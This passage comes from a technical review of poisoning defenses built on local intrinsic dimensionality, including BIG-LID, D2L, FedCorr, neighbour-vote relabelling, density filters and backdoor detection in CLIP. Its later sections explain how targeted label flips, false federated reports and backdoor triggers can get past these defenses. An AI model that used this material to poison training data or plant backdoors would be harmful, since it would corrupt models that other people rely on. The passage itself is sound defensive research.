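Weerasinghe and colleagues describe BIG-LID as "unsupervised" and "black-box", which is accurate in the sense that the defender needs no examples of poison. This makes BIG-LID easier to use than K-LID-SVM. But the defender does need a validation set to measure influence and choose the final model, and Weerasinghe and colleagues don't say whether that set is clean.

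A clean validation set would be a form of supervision, because someone must know that its points are trustworthy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, notes that only a few defenses of this type require clean validation data. A defender with such data could also add it to the training set, but the experiments did not test this.

The alternative is to set aside part of the collected data. Müller and colleagues argue that a defender must assume this split contains poison too, which could undermine both uses of the validation set. In the earlier example of nine clean points at 0.2 and one poisoned point at 1.0, the prediction was 0.28 without a defense and about 0.21 when the poisoned point had a low weight. The table shows how two validation sets would score these predictions.

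| Validation set | Mean squared error at 0.28 | Mean squared error at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| All points at 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.0001 |
| One point in ten at 1.0 | 0.0576 | 0.0625 |

The undefended model has lower error on the poisoned validation set, so step 7 would choose the wrong model. Step 2 would also fail. At 0.28, the poisoned validation error is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and every training point appears to have no influence. With real data, the gradient would not be exactly zero, but much of it could come from random differences between the training and validation sets.

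*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five other defenses with contaminated sets of supposedly clean data. The most similar to BIG-LID is MW-Net, which uses a small clean set to learn sample weights. An image classifier trained on data with 20 percent of its labels randomly flipped reached 70.0 percent accuracy without a defense and 91.2 percent with MW-Net and 100 clean examples. When 20 of those examples had wrong labels, accuracy fell to 81.8 percent. A random sample of the training data would contain about the same share of wrong labels, so MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit without a clean set.

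BIG-LID might lose more because random flips partly cancel out, whereas the attacker it faces pushes the model in a chosen direction. Another defense in the same tests was far more fragile, detecting 99.95 percent of poisoned images with a clean set but only 3.11 percent when one of the set's 100 examples was poisoned.

Checking the validation set by hand may not solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting poisoned images with changed labels but did little better than chance when only the features had changed. Small changes in a table of house data could be even harder to spot. *SAGE* (2026) describes a defense that uses a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. This defense doesn't need a completely clean set, but it does need known examples of poison, which BIG-LID was designed to do without.

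### Data with no poison

The mixture model always fits two curves, even when there is only one kind of point. If none of the training data is poisoned, the second curve will probably describe clean points with unusually high LIDs, and BIG-LID will treat those points as suspicious. Weerasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture assumes neither group shrinks to nothing.

Low weights and a clean validation set should limit the harm. However, the published algorithm selects only among models retrained after it searches for suspect points, so it can't return the original, equally weighted model even if that model has the lowest validation error. Adding the original model to the candidates would be a simple improvement.

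Lin, Roy and colleagues, in *Model Residuals as Shields*, used a nonlinear kernel model to measure other defenses' false alarms on unpoisoned data. On electrical grid stability data, SEVER flagged 6,072 of 8,000 clean points when run with a default setting that assumes 30 percent of the data is poisoned. Mean squared error rose by only 4 percent. Their own defense flagged 253 points but raised the error by 5 percent, so the number of false alarms is a poor guide to how much they increase the error.

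The same result limits the claim that nonlinear data has little redundancy. The kernel model had 40 training points for each of its 200 coefficients, so it could lose many points and still have enough. Redundancy depends on the amount of data relative to the complexity of the curve, so deletion may be less harmful on large data sets than it was in the BIG-LID experiments.

### What LID adds

Weerasinghe and colleagues report no test that isolates the LID step. They say that influence alone was not enough for a capable defense, but give no error figures for a version without LID. BIG-LID also trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, which could reduce the error even if LID were poor at identifying poisoned data.

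A direct test would run the same algorithm but choose suspects at random from the influential points, keeping the number chosen in each round and the low weight they receive the same. Another version could replace LID with the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. If either did as well as BIG-LID, most of the benefit would come from something other than local dimension.

The code is public, but no independent replication appears to have been published as of December 2026. Lin and colleagues later compared their defense for nonlinear regression with iTrim, Huber regression and SEVER, but not BIG-LID.

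## Neural network experiments: training on randomly wrong labels

The SVM and regression defenses measure LID on the training data itself, where the distances between points never change. A neural network represents each input internally, and these representations change as it trains. Training pulls together the representations of inputs that share a label, so a wrong label can affect LID measured on them.

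Two methods use this effect. Dimensionality-driven learning (D2L) tracks the average LID of the training data to determine when to stop relying on the labels. FedCorr compares average LID across participants in federated learning to find those with many wrong labels. Both methods were designed for random mistakes, and neither was tested on label flips chosen by an attacker.

### Average LID falls, then rises

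Networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual wrong labels, as *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) notes. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for signs of this in LID. They trained a 5-layer network on MNIST and a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with 40 percent of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. Throughout training, they estimated LID from the second-to-last layer's outputs for 10 batches of 128 images and averaged the estimates.

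With correct labels, average LID fell and then levelled off as test accuracy reached its highest value. With wrong labels, LID fell less and then rose steadily, while test accuracy climbed and then dropped. The same happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

Ma and colleagues explain the rise with the same argument that applies to a point moved by an attacker. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", training gradually moves its representation toward those of dogs. It still differs from them, so it becomes an outlier among them and raises the local dimension around it.

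The estimates are rough because D2L finds the 20 nearest neighbours within batches of only 128 examples. Averaging 1,280 estimates removes much of the chance error but not the bias from such wide neighbourhoods. Because the batches are small, computing the estimates takes only 1 or 2 percent of training time.

### The turning point and the new labels

D2L has four steps.

1. The network trains normally, and the defender records the average LID after each epoch, or pass through the training data.
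2. The defender compares each new average with those of the preceding w epochs. If it exceeds their mean by more than two standard deviations, the defender treats this as the turning point.
3. The defender restores the model from the epoch before.
4. For the rest of training, the defender replaces each label with a mixture of the label and the network's own prediction.

Suppose w is 5 and the last five averages are 5.0, 4.9, 4.8, 4.9 and 4.9. Their mean is 4.9 and their standard deviation is about 0.06, so any average above roughly 5.03 marks the turning point.

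The mixture is

y* = αy + (1 − α)ŷ,

where y is the given label and ŷ is the class that the network currently predicts. The factor α depends on the epoch i, the total number of epochs T, and the average LID:

α = exp[−(i/T) × (LID now / lowest earlier LID)].

At epoch 60 of 120, with an average LID of 6 and an earlier minimum of 4, α is exp(−0.5 × 1.5), or 0.47. If an image is labeled "dog" and the network predicts "cat", the new target is 47 percent dog and 53 percent cat. If the network predicts "dog", the target stays the same.

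Every image in an epoch has the same α, so LID describes the whole training run and does not identify which labels are wrong. Only the network's prediction distinguishes one image from another. Mixing the label with the prediction helps when the prediction is right and the label is wrong, but does harm when the reverse is true. A wrong label that the network has already memorized gets no correction.

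The formula also depends heavily on the epoch. The table gives α at three stages of training after the turning point.

| Share of training completed | α if LID is at its earlier minimum | α if LID is 1.5 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Even if LID never rises again, the given labels lose almost two-thirds of their weight by the end of training. D2L kept LID lower than the other methods did in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the ratio may have stayed close to 1. In that case, LID would have mattered mainly for choosing when to start mixing. Ma and colleagues did not test how much LID contributes by comparing D2L with a version that starts mixing at a fixed epoch and lowers α on a fixed schedule.

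### D2L's accuracy

Ma and colleagues tested noise rates of 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent on four image data sets, with five runs each. The table gives test accuracy in percent at two of these rates. Ordinary training uses the labels as they are. Boot-hard also mixes the given labels with the network's predicted labels, but without using LID. Forward correction adjusts the network's predictions using the probability that each class's label was changed to each of the others.

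| Data set and noise rate | Ordinary training | Boot-hard | Forward correction | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% | 88.02 | 87.69 | 96.45 | 98.84 |
| MNIST, 60% | 45.51 | 50.45 | 82.88 | 94.73 |
| SVHN, 20% | 79.10 | 81.21 | 85.51 | 87.63 |
| SVHN, 60% | 38.54 | 47.61 | 62.57 | 80.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 81.52 | 81.19 | 84.61 | 85.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 67.03 | 70.57 | 72.41 | 72.84 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 52.88 | 58.49 | 60.25 | 62.20 |
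| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.09 | 36.65 | 41.22 | 42.27 |

D2L had the highest accuracy in all 12 tests with wrong labels. Its lead over forward correction was 18 points on SVHN at 60 percent noise. On CIFAR-10, the lead was only about half a point at every noise rate, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. With correct labels, forward correction was slightly better on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

D2L's improvement over boot-hard suggests that the start time and strength of the mixing matter. But the two methods differ in both, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of LID.

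### FedCorr: finding participants with wrong labels

In federated learning, the server never sees the training data, so it cannot check the labels. *FedCorr* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has each participant send one extra number with its model update. The participant runs its local model on its own data and computes the LID of each vector of predicted class probabilities relative to the others, with k = 20. It then reports the average LID.

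A model trained on correct labels tends to give nearly all the probability to one class, so its predictions form a tight group for each class. Random wrong labels push predictions away from these groups in different directions, which raises LID.

FedCorr has three stages. The numbers below are the settings for CIFAR-10, which Xu and colleagues divided among 100 participants.

1. **Finding and correcting labels.** Each participant trains once in each of five iterations. After each iteration, the server adds up every participant's LID scores so far and fits a mixture of two bell curves to the totals. It flags the participants in the high-LID group. Each flagged participant then fits a second mixture to its images' losses and treats the high-loss images as suspects. The suspects' share of the data becomes the participant's estimated noise level. The participant takes the half of the suspects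 with the highest losses and relabels those for which the shared model gives some class a probability of at least 0.5.
2. **Fine-tuning.** For 500 rounds, the server trains only with participants whose estimated noise level is below 10 percent. The others then use the improved model to relabel more of their images.
3. **Ordinary training.** All participants, including those flagged earlier, train together for 450 rounds on the corrected labels.

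For example, if a flagged participant has 500 images and 300 are suspects, its estimated noise level is 60 percent. The 150 suspects with the highest losses are candidates for new labels. If the shared model is confident enough about 120 of them, the participant changes those 120 and keeps the other labels until the next iteration.

A flagged participant therefore stays in the system, and its data still contributes to the final model. The method uses LID to select participants and loss to select images.

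The server uses running totals because the scores for a single iteration become less informative as training continues. In one experiment, the scores of clean and noisy participants separated well after the second and third iterations but began to overlap after the fourth, while the totals remained separate. Xu and colleagues suggest that the scores overlap because models start to fit the wrong labels and earlier corrections make the participants more alike. If participants can join late, a newcomer with many wrong labels may look clean because its total is still low.

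### FedCorr's accuracy and the role of LID

In the tests below, Xu and colleagues made a chosen share of the participants noisy by replacing between 50 and 100 percent of each one's labels with labels drawn at random from all the classes. The table compares FedCorr with the best competing federated method in each test. Accuracy is the highest each method reached on the test set during training, averaged over five runs. This measure favours methods whose accuracy peaks and then declines.

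| Share of participants with noisy labels | CIFAR-10, best rival | CIFAR-10, FedCorr | CIFAR-100, best rival | CIFAR-100, FedCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.11 | 93.82 | 72.41 | 72.56 |
| 40% | 88.31 | 94.15 | 65.09 | 74.43 |
| 60% | 85.25 | 92.50 | 57.51 | 66.78 |
| 80% | 80.59 | 90.59 | 51.24 | 59.10 |

In the last row, where about 60 percent of all labels are random, FedCorr lost only about 3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best rival lost more than 12. FedCorr also led by at least 7 points when the participants had different mixes of CIFAR-10 classes. Its lead was much smaller on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with real labelling errors, where it reached 72.55 percent and the best federated rival reached 71.78.

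Xu and colleagues tested the parts of FedCorr by removing or changing them one at a time. When 80 percent of participants had noisy labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.59 percent to 88.77 without label correction and to 83.81 without fine-tuning. It fell most, to 72.71, when more than one participant trained at a time in the first stage. FedCorr normally trains one at a time in that stage, which keeps averaging from erasing the distinctive features of each local model.

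None of these tests removed the LID step. A simple alternative would be to have every participant estimate its noise level by looking for high-loss images. Without that comparison, the accuracy figures show that FedCorr works well against random noise, but not how much of its success depends on LID.

### Later studies of dimension and label noise

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find related changes in dimension, although none repeats the D2L or FedCorr measurements exactly. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured local dimension by counting the main directions of variation among each point's 10 nearest neighbours. On CIFAR-10, with up to half of the labels selected for random replacement, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.946 with the noise level. *Less is More* (Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues, 2025) found that local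 dimension fell and then rose as a language model began to overfit in a text classification task.

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports a similar expansion in the gradients of several image networks. It measures effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the gradients occupy. Effective rank rose while the networks memorized wrong labels but collapsed later in training. If LID behaves the same way in long training runs, a low LID late in training would not mean that the network had ignored the wrong labels.

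By contrast, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *FNBench*, a comparison of federated learning methods for handling wrong labels, that more label noise made the shared model's representations occupy fewer dimensions. The findings are compatible because they measured the spread of the whole test set, while LID measures the spread around single points. For example, if the class centres lie almost on a line and the points around each centre scatter in every direction, the whole set has low dimension but each neighbourhood has high dimension.

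The early-learning pattern was also less reliable in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. When participants had different noise rates, test accuracy no longer showed a clear early rise followed by a fall. This does not directly contradict FedCorr, which measures local models rather than the shared one, but it is a reason to doubt that a D2L-style turning point would appear in a shared federated model.

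The choice of layer may matter too. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared networks of different sizes by checking whether points close in one representation are also close in another. In very large networks, moderate label noise hardly changed the hidden layers but strongly changed the final outputs. FedCorr measures LID at the output, where such noise should be easier to see, while D2L measures it one layer earlier. However, LID depends on the ratios of distances, which can change even when the nearest neighbours stay the same.

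### Comparison with current methods

D2L's accuracy is no longer competitive. A newer method, *CoLafier* (Zhang, Hu and Rundensteiner, 2024), uses LID to judge individual images. One of its two networks receives both an image and its label, so the label directly affects the distances. To keep this network from copying its input label, the method also trains it to predict the original label when given a random different one.

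Mislabelled images tended to have higher LID in this network. CoLafier computes LID for two altered copies of each image. It gives the image a high weight in the ordinary loss if both values are low, and treats the label as probably wrong if both are high. It can also replace a label when the second network's prediction gives a lower LID. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and includes DISC, a 2023 method that does not use LID, for comparison.

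| Label errors | Ordinary training | DISC | CoLafier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 83.31 | 95.99 | 95.32 |
| Random, 50% | 56.41 | 95.03 | 93.64 |
| Random, 80% | 18.52 | 81.84 | 84.42 |
| Between neighbouring classes, 40% | 77.06 | 94.20 | 94.67 |
| Human mistakes, about 40% | 77.69 | 90.20 | 92.65 |

With 20 percent random label noise, CoLafier raised accuracy by 12 points over ordinary training, while D2L raised it by less than 4 in its own experiments. The two experiments used different networks, but ordinary training reached similar accuracy in both. DISC did about as well as CoLafier overall, so high accuracy on these tests does not require LID. Zhang and colleagues removed several parts of CoLafier to measure their effects, but every version still used LID.

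FedCorr is also no longer the leading method. *Local K-Similarity Constraint for Federated Learning with Label Noise* (2025) reports higher accuracy than FedCorr and the other methods it was compared with at nearly all noise settings. Jiang and colleagues left FedCorr out of their comparison of 18 methods, citing the amount of computation LID requires and the difficulty of dividing training rounds among FedCorr's stages. Two of the strongest methods they tested, FedNoRo and FedELC, also separate clean participants from noisy ones, but FedNoRo does so using losses for each class instead of LID. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data and noise rates from 0 to 80 percent, FedNoRo and FedELC scored 57.3 and 57.7 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 44.5 percent for plain federated averaging.

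### Why chosen flips are harder

Random label errors partly cancel out because they are spread across the wrong classes. Suppose 60 percent of the labels in a ten-class data set change to random wrong classes. In each class, 40 percent of the examples keep their correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 6.7 percent. The correct label is still six times as common as any other, so a network that learns the most consistent pattern will learn the correct labels.

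An attacker can do more damage with far fewer flips. Relabelling 60 percent of the cats as dogs changes only 6 percent of the labels in the whole data set, but leaves most cats labelled "dog". An attacker can also concentrate flips on the examples that affect the model most. In the SVM experiments, the strongest attacks did far more damage than random flips.

Concentrated flips could cause D2L's correction to corrupt correct labels. If the network learns early that cats are dogs, its predictions will match the attacker's labels. In the earlier example with an α of 0.47, a correctly labelled cat would then get a target that is 53 percent dog. The turning point might also be harder to detect, because 6 percent of the images have little effect on the average LID. If their LID doubled from 5 to 10 and the rest stayed at 5, the average would rise only to 5.3.

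FedCorr could miss an attacker who relabels every cat in its own data as a dog. The local model can learn this rule as easily as a correct one, so its predictions may still form tight groups with low LID. The server would then treat the participant as clean and leave it out of the step that looks for high losses. A dishonest participant could also report a false LID score, which the server cannot check. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the usual assumption that participants cooperate.

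These failures are predicted, because the D2L and FedCorr experiments used only random noise, apart from the real errors in Clothing1M. Ma and colleagues list label errors that favour particular classes as an open problem. CoLafier's tests include such errors, but no attacker chose them to cause damage.

Sun and colleagues flipped labels within pairs of similar or dissimilar classes and measured persistence, which summarizes how long loops in the data last as the distance for connecting points grows. Persistence was 1.4 times as high for dissimilar pairs. An attacker who flips labels only between similar classes might therefore be harder to detect, although this experiment did not measure LID.

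More recent federated research often treats deliberate flips as a separate problem from random label noise. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) tests random noise by replacing 50 or 80 percent of some participants' labels with random wrong ones. In a separate test, malicious participants relabel class 1 as class 0, and the paper measures the attack's success by the share of class 1 test examples that the model assigns to class 0. *AntiFLipper* (2025) describes a defense specifically against label-flipping attacks.

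## Comparisons with simpler neighbour-based checks

LID defenses start from the distances between a point and its nearest neighbours, but a defender can use the same neighbours more simply, by checking whether the point is far from them or whether its label differs from theirs. Few experiments compare these checks with LID on poisoned data. In the most extensive one, on images and captions with backdoors, Huang and colleagues found that the distance to a point's sixteenth-nearest neighbour was a far more reliable sign of poison than LID.

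### Relabelling by a vote of neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed a defense that corrects suspicious labels. For each training point, the defender finds the k nearest other points. If the most common label among them has at least a share η of the total, the point takes that label. Otherwise it keeps its own. The defender can repeat this until no labels change.

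The threshold η lies between 0.5 and 1. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so η = 0.5 gives every training point its neighbours' majority label.

The defense relies on the most damaging flips being far from the boundary, where nearly all of a point's neighbours still have its original label. Near the boundary, the neighbours' vote will also change some correct labels. Paudice and colleagues expect this to happen about equally often in both classes, so that the errors barely move the boundary.

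The attacker flips one label at a time. To choose each flip, the attacker retrains the classifier with every remaining option and keeps the one that most increases the loss on validation data. Choosing 20 flips among 100 points this way takes 1,810 rounds of training, while trying every combination would take about 5 × 10²⁰. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm but does not plan for the relabelling.

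Paudice and colleagues tested a linear classifier, trained with the same slack penalty as an SVM, on breast cancer diagnoses, spam, and handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST. They used 100 training points and averaged the results over ten random splits. With 20 percent of the labels flipped and no defense, error rose to 2.8 times its clean level on the cancer data, 4.5 times on spam and 6.0 times on MNIST. Relabelling with η = 0.5 reduced error to about its clean level on the cancer and spam data, and to slightly above it on MNIST. Without an attack, relabelling increased error slightly.

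Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 trusted validation points that the attacker could not alter, the same number as in the training set. The choice of k mattered somewhat on the cancer data, where a larger k worked better against many flips and a smaller k against few. Raising η weakened the defense because fewer flipped points reached the threshold.

### Where the vote and the LID ratio disagree

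In the earlier example of a flipped label, the point had four class A neighbours at distances of 1 to 4, and the nearest class B points were at 10 to 12. Suppose there is also a fifth class A point at a distance of 5. After the attacker relabels the original point as B, its five nearest neighbours all belong to class A and its cross-class LID is a suspicious 5.9, so both the neighbour vote and the LID check detect the flip.

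The table compares this case with three others. The vote uses five neighbours and η = 0.5, and cross-class LID uses the four nearest points of each label. The last column shows an even simpler check, which divides the mean distance to the four nearest points with the same label by the mean distance to the four nearest with the other label.

| Point | Same-label distances | Other-label distances | Result of the vote | Cross-class LID | Distance ratio |
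|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, alone | 10, 10.5, 11, 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Corrected, 5 to 0 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Flipped, with two flipped neighbours | 1, 2, 10, 10.5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Corrected, 3 to 2 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| Correct, in a spread-out class | 1, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | Kept, 4 to 1 | 5.9 | 0.09 |
| Correct, near a crowded class | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5, 5.25, 5.5, 6 | Wrongly changed, 3 to 2 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

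Cross-class LID is 5.9 for both the lone flipped point and the correct point in the third row. LID depends only on how the distances within each class compare with one another, so the ratio does not show which class is closer. A correctly labelled point can look suspicious if its own class varies in many directions and the other class stretches away from it in a line. (K-LID does depend on the scale of the distances, so its ratios would differ from these.)

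The vote fails in the last row because the other class is more crowded. A threshold above 0.6 would prevent this mistake but leave the flipped label in the second row uncorrected.

The distance ratio is above 1 for both flipped points and below 1 for both correct ones. This example shows that the distances contain useful information that the LID ratio leaves out, but four invented points can't show how often each check fails on real data.

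The defenses also treat suspected points differently, with the neighbour vote relabelling them and K-LID-SVM reducing their weight. Correctly relabelling a flipped point restores its full value for training, while a weight of 0.1 loses most of that value. But if the vote wrongly relabels a clean point, it adds a false label at full weight, whereas K-LID-SVM would only have reduced the influence of a correct label.

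### A density filter and the dimension of a whole data set

Another simple check is whether a point belongs to the main mass of points with its label. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2020) studied a filter based on DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm.

1. The defender takes the points with one label and counts how many lie within a radius r of each. A point with more than a set minimum is a core point.
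2. The defender links core points that lie within r of each other, and adds any other point within r of a core point to that point's cluster.
3. The defender keeps the largest cluster and deletes everything else.
4. The defender repeats this for the other label and trains an ordinary SVM on what remains.

Because each label has its own clusters, a flipped point usually stands apart from the points that now share its label. The filter deletes every cluster except the largest, so it can also remove poisoned points that sit close together, which LID can miss.

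Ding and colleagues proved that the filter removes all of the poison and none of the clean data if the poison lies farther than some gap δ from the region of clean data, that region has a smooth enough boundary, and there are enough clean points to leave no holes in it. If the two classes overlap, a flipped point can land inside the other class, and the theorem does not cover such points.

The number of clean points needed depends on the doubling dimension of the data, which is the smallest ρ for which 2^ρ balls of radius r can cover the data in any ball of radius 2r. This number grows at least as fast as (Δ/δ)^(2ρ), where Δ is the width of the clean region and δ is the gap. If the region is ten times as wide as the gap, raising ρ by one multiplies the requirement by at least 100. The number of features does not appear in the bound. Ding and colleagues say the bound is probably too strict,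 because a defense can work well without removing every poisoned point.

Doubling dimension and LID both measure how quickly data accumulates as a ball grows. Doubling dimension is one number for a whole data set, and here it determines how much data the filter needs, though the filter never calculates it. LID differs from point to point, and the LID defenses use it to decide which points to trust.

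Ding and colleagues tested how dimension affects defenses, using artificial data with two classes, each lying on a surface defined by a random polynomial. They used the polynomial's degree as a rough stand-in for doubling dimension, which is hard to calculate. Raising the degree from 25 to 65 sharply reduced the accuracy of most defenses, while changing the number of features from 50 to 200 had less effect. On three real data sets with 4 to 10 percent poison, the DBSCAN filter gave considerably better accuracy than the other defenses, which included a robust SVM and four other filters but none that used LID.

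In these tests, Ding and colleagues adjusted the filter's r until the largest cluster had as many points as the clean data, which requires knowing how many points are poisoned. TRIM also requires knowing this number.

The closest thing to a direct comparison with LID is K-LID-SVM against CURIE, an earlier filter built on DBSCAN. K-LID-SVM had slightly lower average error, but it also had access to the distributions of clean and poisoned values. Density filters can also fail badly. DBSCAN had an F1 score of at most 0.02 against the tabular-data backdoor described in *CatBack* (2025).

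### LID as a measure of outlierness

Researchers in outlier detection compared LID with density before anyone used it against poisoning. von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015), in *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, took the local outlier factor and replaced density with LID. Their score, IDOS, is

IDOS = (the point's LID) × (the mean of 1/LID over its neighbours).

An ordinary point has an IDOS of about 1, and a point with an unusually high LID has a higher one. IDOS is almost the reciprocal of N-LID, and exactly so when all the neighbours have the same LID. A lone outlier with a LID of 9.9 among neighbours with a LID of 5 has an IDOS of about 2 and an N-LID of about 0.5.

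N-LID CVX therefore treats IDOS's outliers as trustworthy. The poisoned point in Weerasinghe's thesis with an N-LID of 2.89 would have an IDOS of only about 0.5. Replacing density with dimension in the local outlier factor can give either of two opposite rules, depending on which value is the numerator.

von Brünken and colleagues tested IDOS on photographs, music, product reviews and news articles, with outliers that they constructed themselves. On the photographs, it did about as well as the local outlier factor, even though the outliers there typically had LIDs of 10 to 20 and the other images less than 5. On the other three data sets, it did better when they estimated LID from large neighbourhoods. With 5,000 neighbours, 581 of the 720 highest-scoring news articles were true outliers.

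They recommend using less than 5 percent of the data as neighbours, and found that estimates generally stabilise at about 100 neighbours. Meeting both conditions requires more than 2,000 points. The largest training set in the K-LID-SVM experiments had 1,500, and Weerasinghe and colleagues took at least 10 neighbours from batches of 100. Poor estimates may therefore explain some of the overlap between clean and poisoned values in those experiments.

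Although outliers tend to have high LID, Anderberg and colleagues do not score a point by its own LID. Their method, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), uses the LIDs of the neighbours to correct a comparison of distances. For a point q with neighbours o, the score is

DAO(q) = the mean over neighbours of [d(q)/d(o)]^LID(o),

where d is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor is the same formula with every exponent set to 1.

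The exponent converts a ratio of distances into a ratio of amounts of data. If d(q) is 4 and d(o) is 2, a ball of radius 4 around o should hold twice as much data as a ball of the same radius around q when the data near o is one-dimensional, but 32 times as much when it is five-dimensional. This correction can change which point looks more unusual. The simplified local outlier factor ranks a point whose neighbour distance is 1.5 times its neighbours' above one whose distance is 1.2 times its neighbours'. With the exponent, the first point scores 2.25 in two dimensions, while the second scores 6.2 in ten dimensions and ranks higher.

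To isolate the effect of dimension, Anderberg and colleagues generated data sets with two clusters, one of which always had eight dimensions. When the other cluster also had eight, DAO did no better than the older scores. Its advantage grew as the difference in dimension increased. The advantage was largest over the plain distance to the k-th neighbour, because a single distance threshold flags too many points in the higher-dimensional cluster. On 393 real data sets, DAO's advantage also tended to be larger where LID varied more, but the correlations were weak (0.14 to 0.34). None of these tests involved poisoned data.

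### Backdoored images and captions

Huang and colleagues compared LID, plain neighbour distance, the simplified local outlier factor and DAO on poisoned data. They used about 2.3 million web image-caption pairs and planted backdoors that make CLIP associate a trigger with bananas.

1. The defender trains CLIP on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. For each image, the defender draws a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measures the distances from the image's internal representation to those of the images and captions in the batch.
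3. The defender turns the distances to the 16 nearest neighbours into a score.
4. The defender removes the highest-scoring pairs and trains a new model on the rest.

The table shows how often, in percent, a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one when the trigger is a small patch. It adds the other scores to the LID results given earlier.

| Poisoning rate | LID | Distance to 16th neighbour | Simplified local outlier factor | DAO |
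|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.1% | 69.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 95.4 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

At 10 percent, using 256 neighbours instead of 16 raised the last three scores to at least 99.98 percent, but LID fell to zero.

In the earlier example, when an outlier gained two poisoned companions, its LID fell from 9.9 to 0.46, but the distance to its fourth neighbour fell only from 12 to 10.5. A few close companions change the ratios of the distances much more than they change the distance to the last neighbour, which helps to explain the difference. This can't explain the result at 5 percent, where a batch contains about 100 poisoned images and all 16 neighbours may be poisoned. There, the poisoned images must still have been farther from one another than clean images usually are.

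Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on each of two types of image network. Plain distance beat LID in 19 of the 20 cases, and the simplified local outlier factor and DAO each beat LID in all 20. On one network, LID scored from 43 to 99 percent and plain distance from 97 to almost 100 percent. LID's lowest score on the other network was 13 percent.

Correcting density for dimension did not clearly help either. With the first network, DAO and the simplified local outlier factor never differed by more than 0.04 points. With the second, DAO did worse in eight of the ten attacks. These LID estimates used only 16 neighbours, while Anderberg and colleagues tried up to 780, so DAO might have done better with better estimates.

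Removing the 10 percent of pairs with the highest DAO scores, then retraining, cut the attack's success rate from 67–100 percent to below 1 percent for most triggers. The exceptions were an image filter, at 9.6 percent, and an attack with several triggers and targets, at 15 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point, partly because many of the removed images were useless, such as notices that a picture was no longer available.

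The scores also revealed an accidental backdoor in the original data, created by 798 similar images of a birthday cake with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from these images and tested it on a publicly released model that others had trained, where it worked on 99 percent of test images.

Scoring the whole data set took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors with any of the neighbour-based scores. Two detectors designed for ordinary classifiers took 4.1 and 11.2 hours. But the 15 minutes exclude training the first CLIP model, which takes about 100 processor-hours, and retraining after filtering takes about as long. A defender who had planned to train only once would therefore need roughly twice the processor time.

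Plain distance is not always so effective. In Ding and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, a nearest-neighbour filter had an F1 score below 0.1, while the DBSCAN filter did much better. The poisoned points may have been close to one another, which would make their neighbour distances short.

### Untested comparisons

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare K-LID-SVM with nearest-neighbour relabelling, although Paudice and colleagues proposed relabelling two years before the K-LID preprint. Their results can't be used to show which method works better, because they used a different attack, smaller training sets and only one of the same data sources, MNIST. No 2026 study appears to repeat Huang and colleagues' comparison of LID with distance and density.

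A fair test would give both defenses the same information. K-LID-SVM relied on known distributions of clean and poisoned values, while relabelling used a trusted validation set to choose k. Both could instead use the same small set of checked labels, from which K-LID-SVM would estimate its two distributions.

The test should also separate how suspicious points are detected from how they are treated. A point's sample weight could be the share of its neighbours that have the same label, so a point that matches one of its five neighbours would get a weight of 0.2. Training the same weighted SVM once with these weights and once with the K-LID weights would show which measure gives better weights. In regression, the equivalent test would use the local outlier factor or the plain neighbour distance as the input to N-LID CVX's convex curve and leave the rest of the defense unchanged.

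## Tests with attackers who account for the defense

Most experiments on LID defenses use an attacker who does not know the defense exists. A stealthy attacker accepts less damage to make the poison look like clean data, without targeting any particular defense. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and chooses the poison to get past it.

The table shows which attackers each LID defense faced in its designers' own experiments.

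| Defense | Attacker unaware of the defense | Stealthy attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-LID-SVM | Five label-flipping and three feature attacks | Partly (RA and CG) | None |
| N-LID LR and N-LID CVX | Two versions of a gradient attack | None | None |
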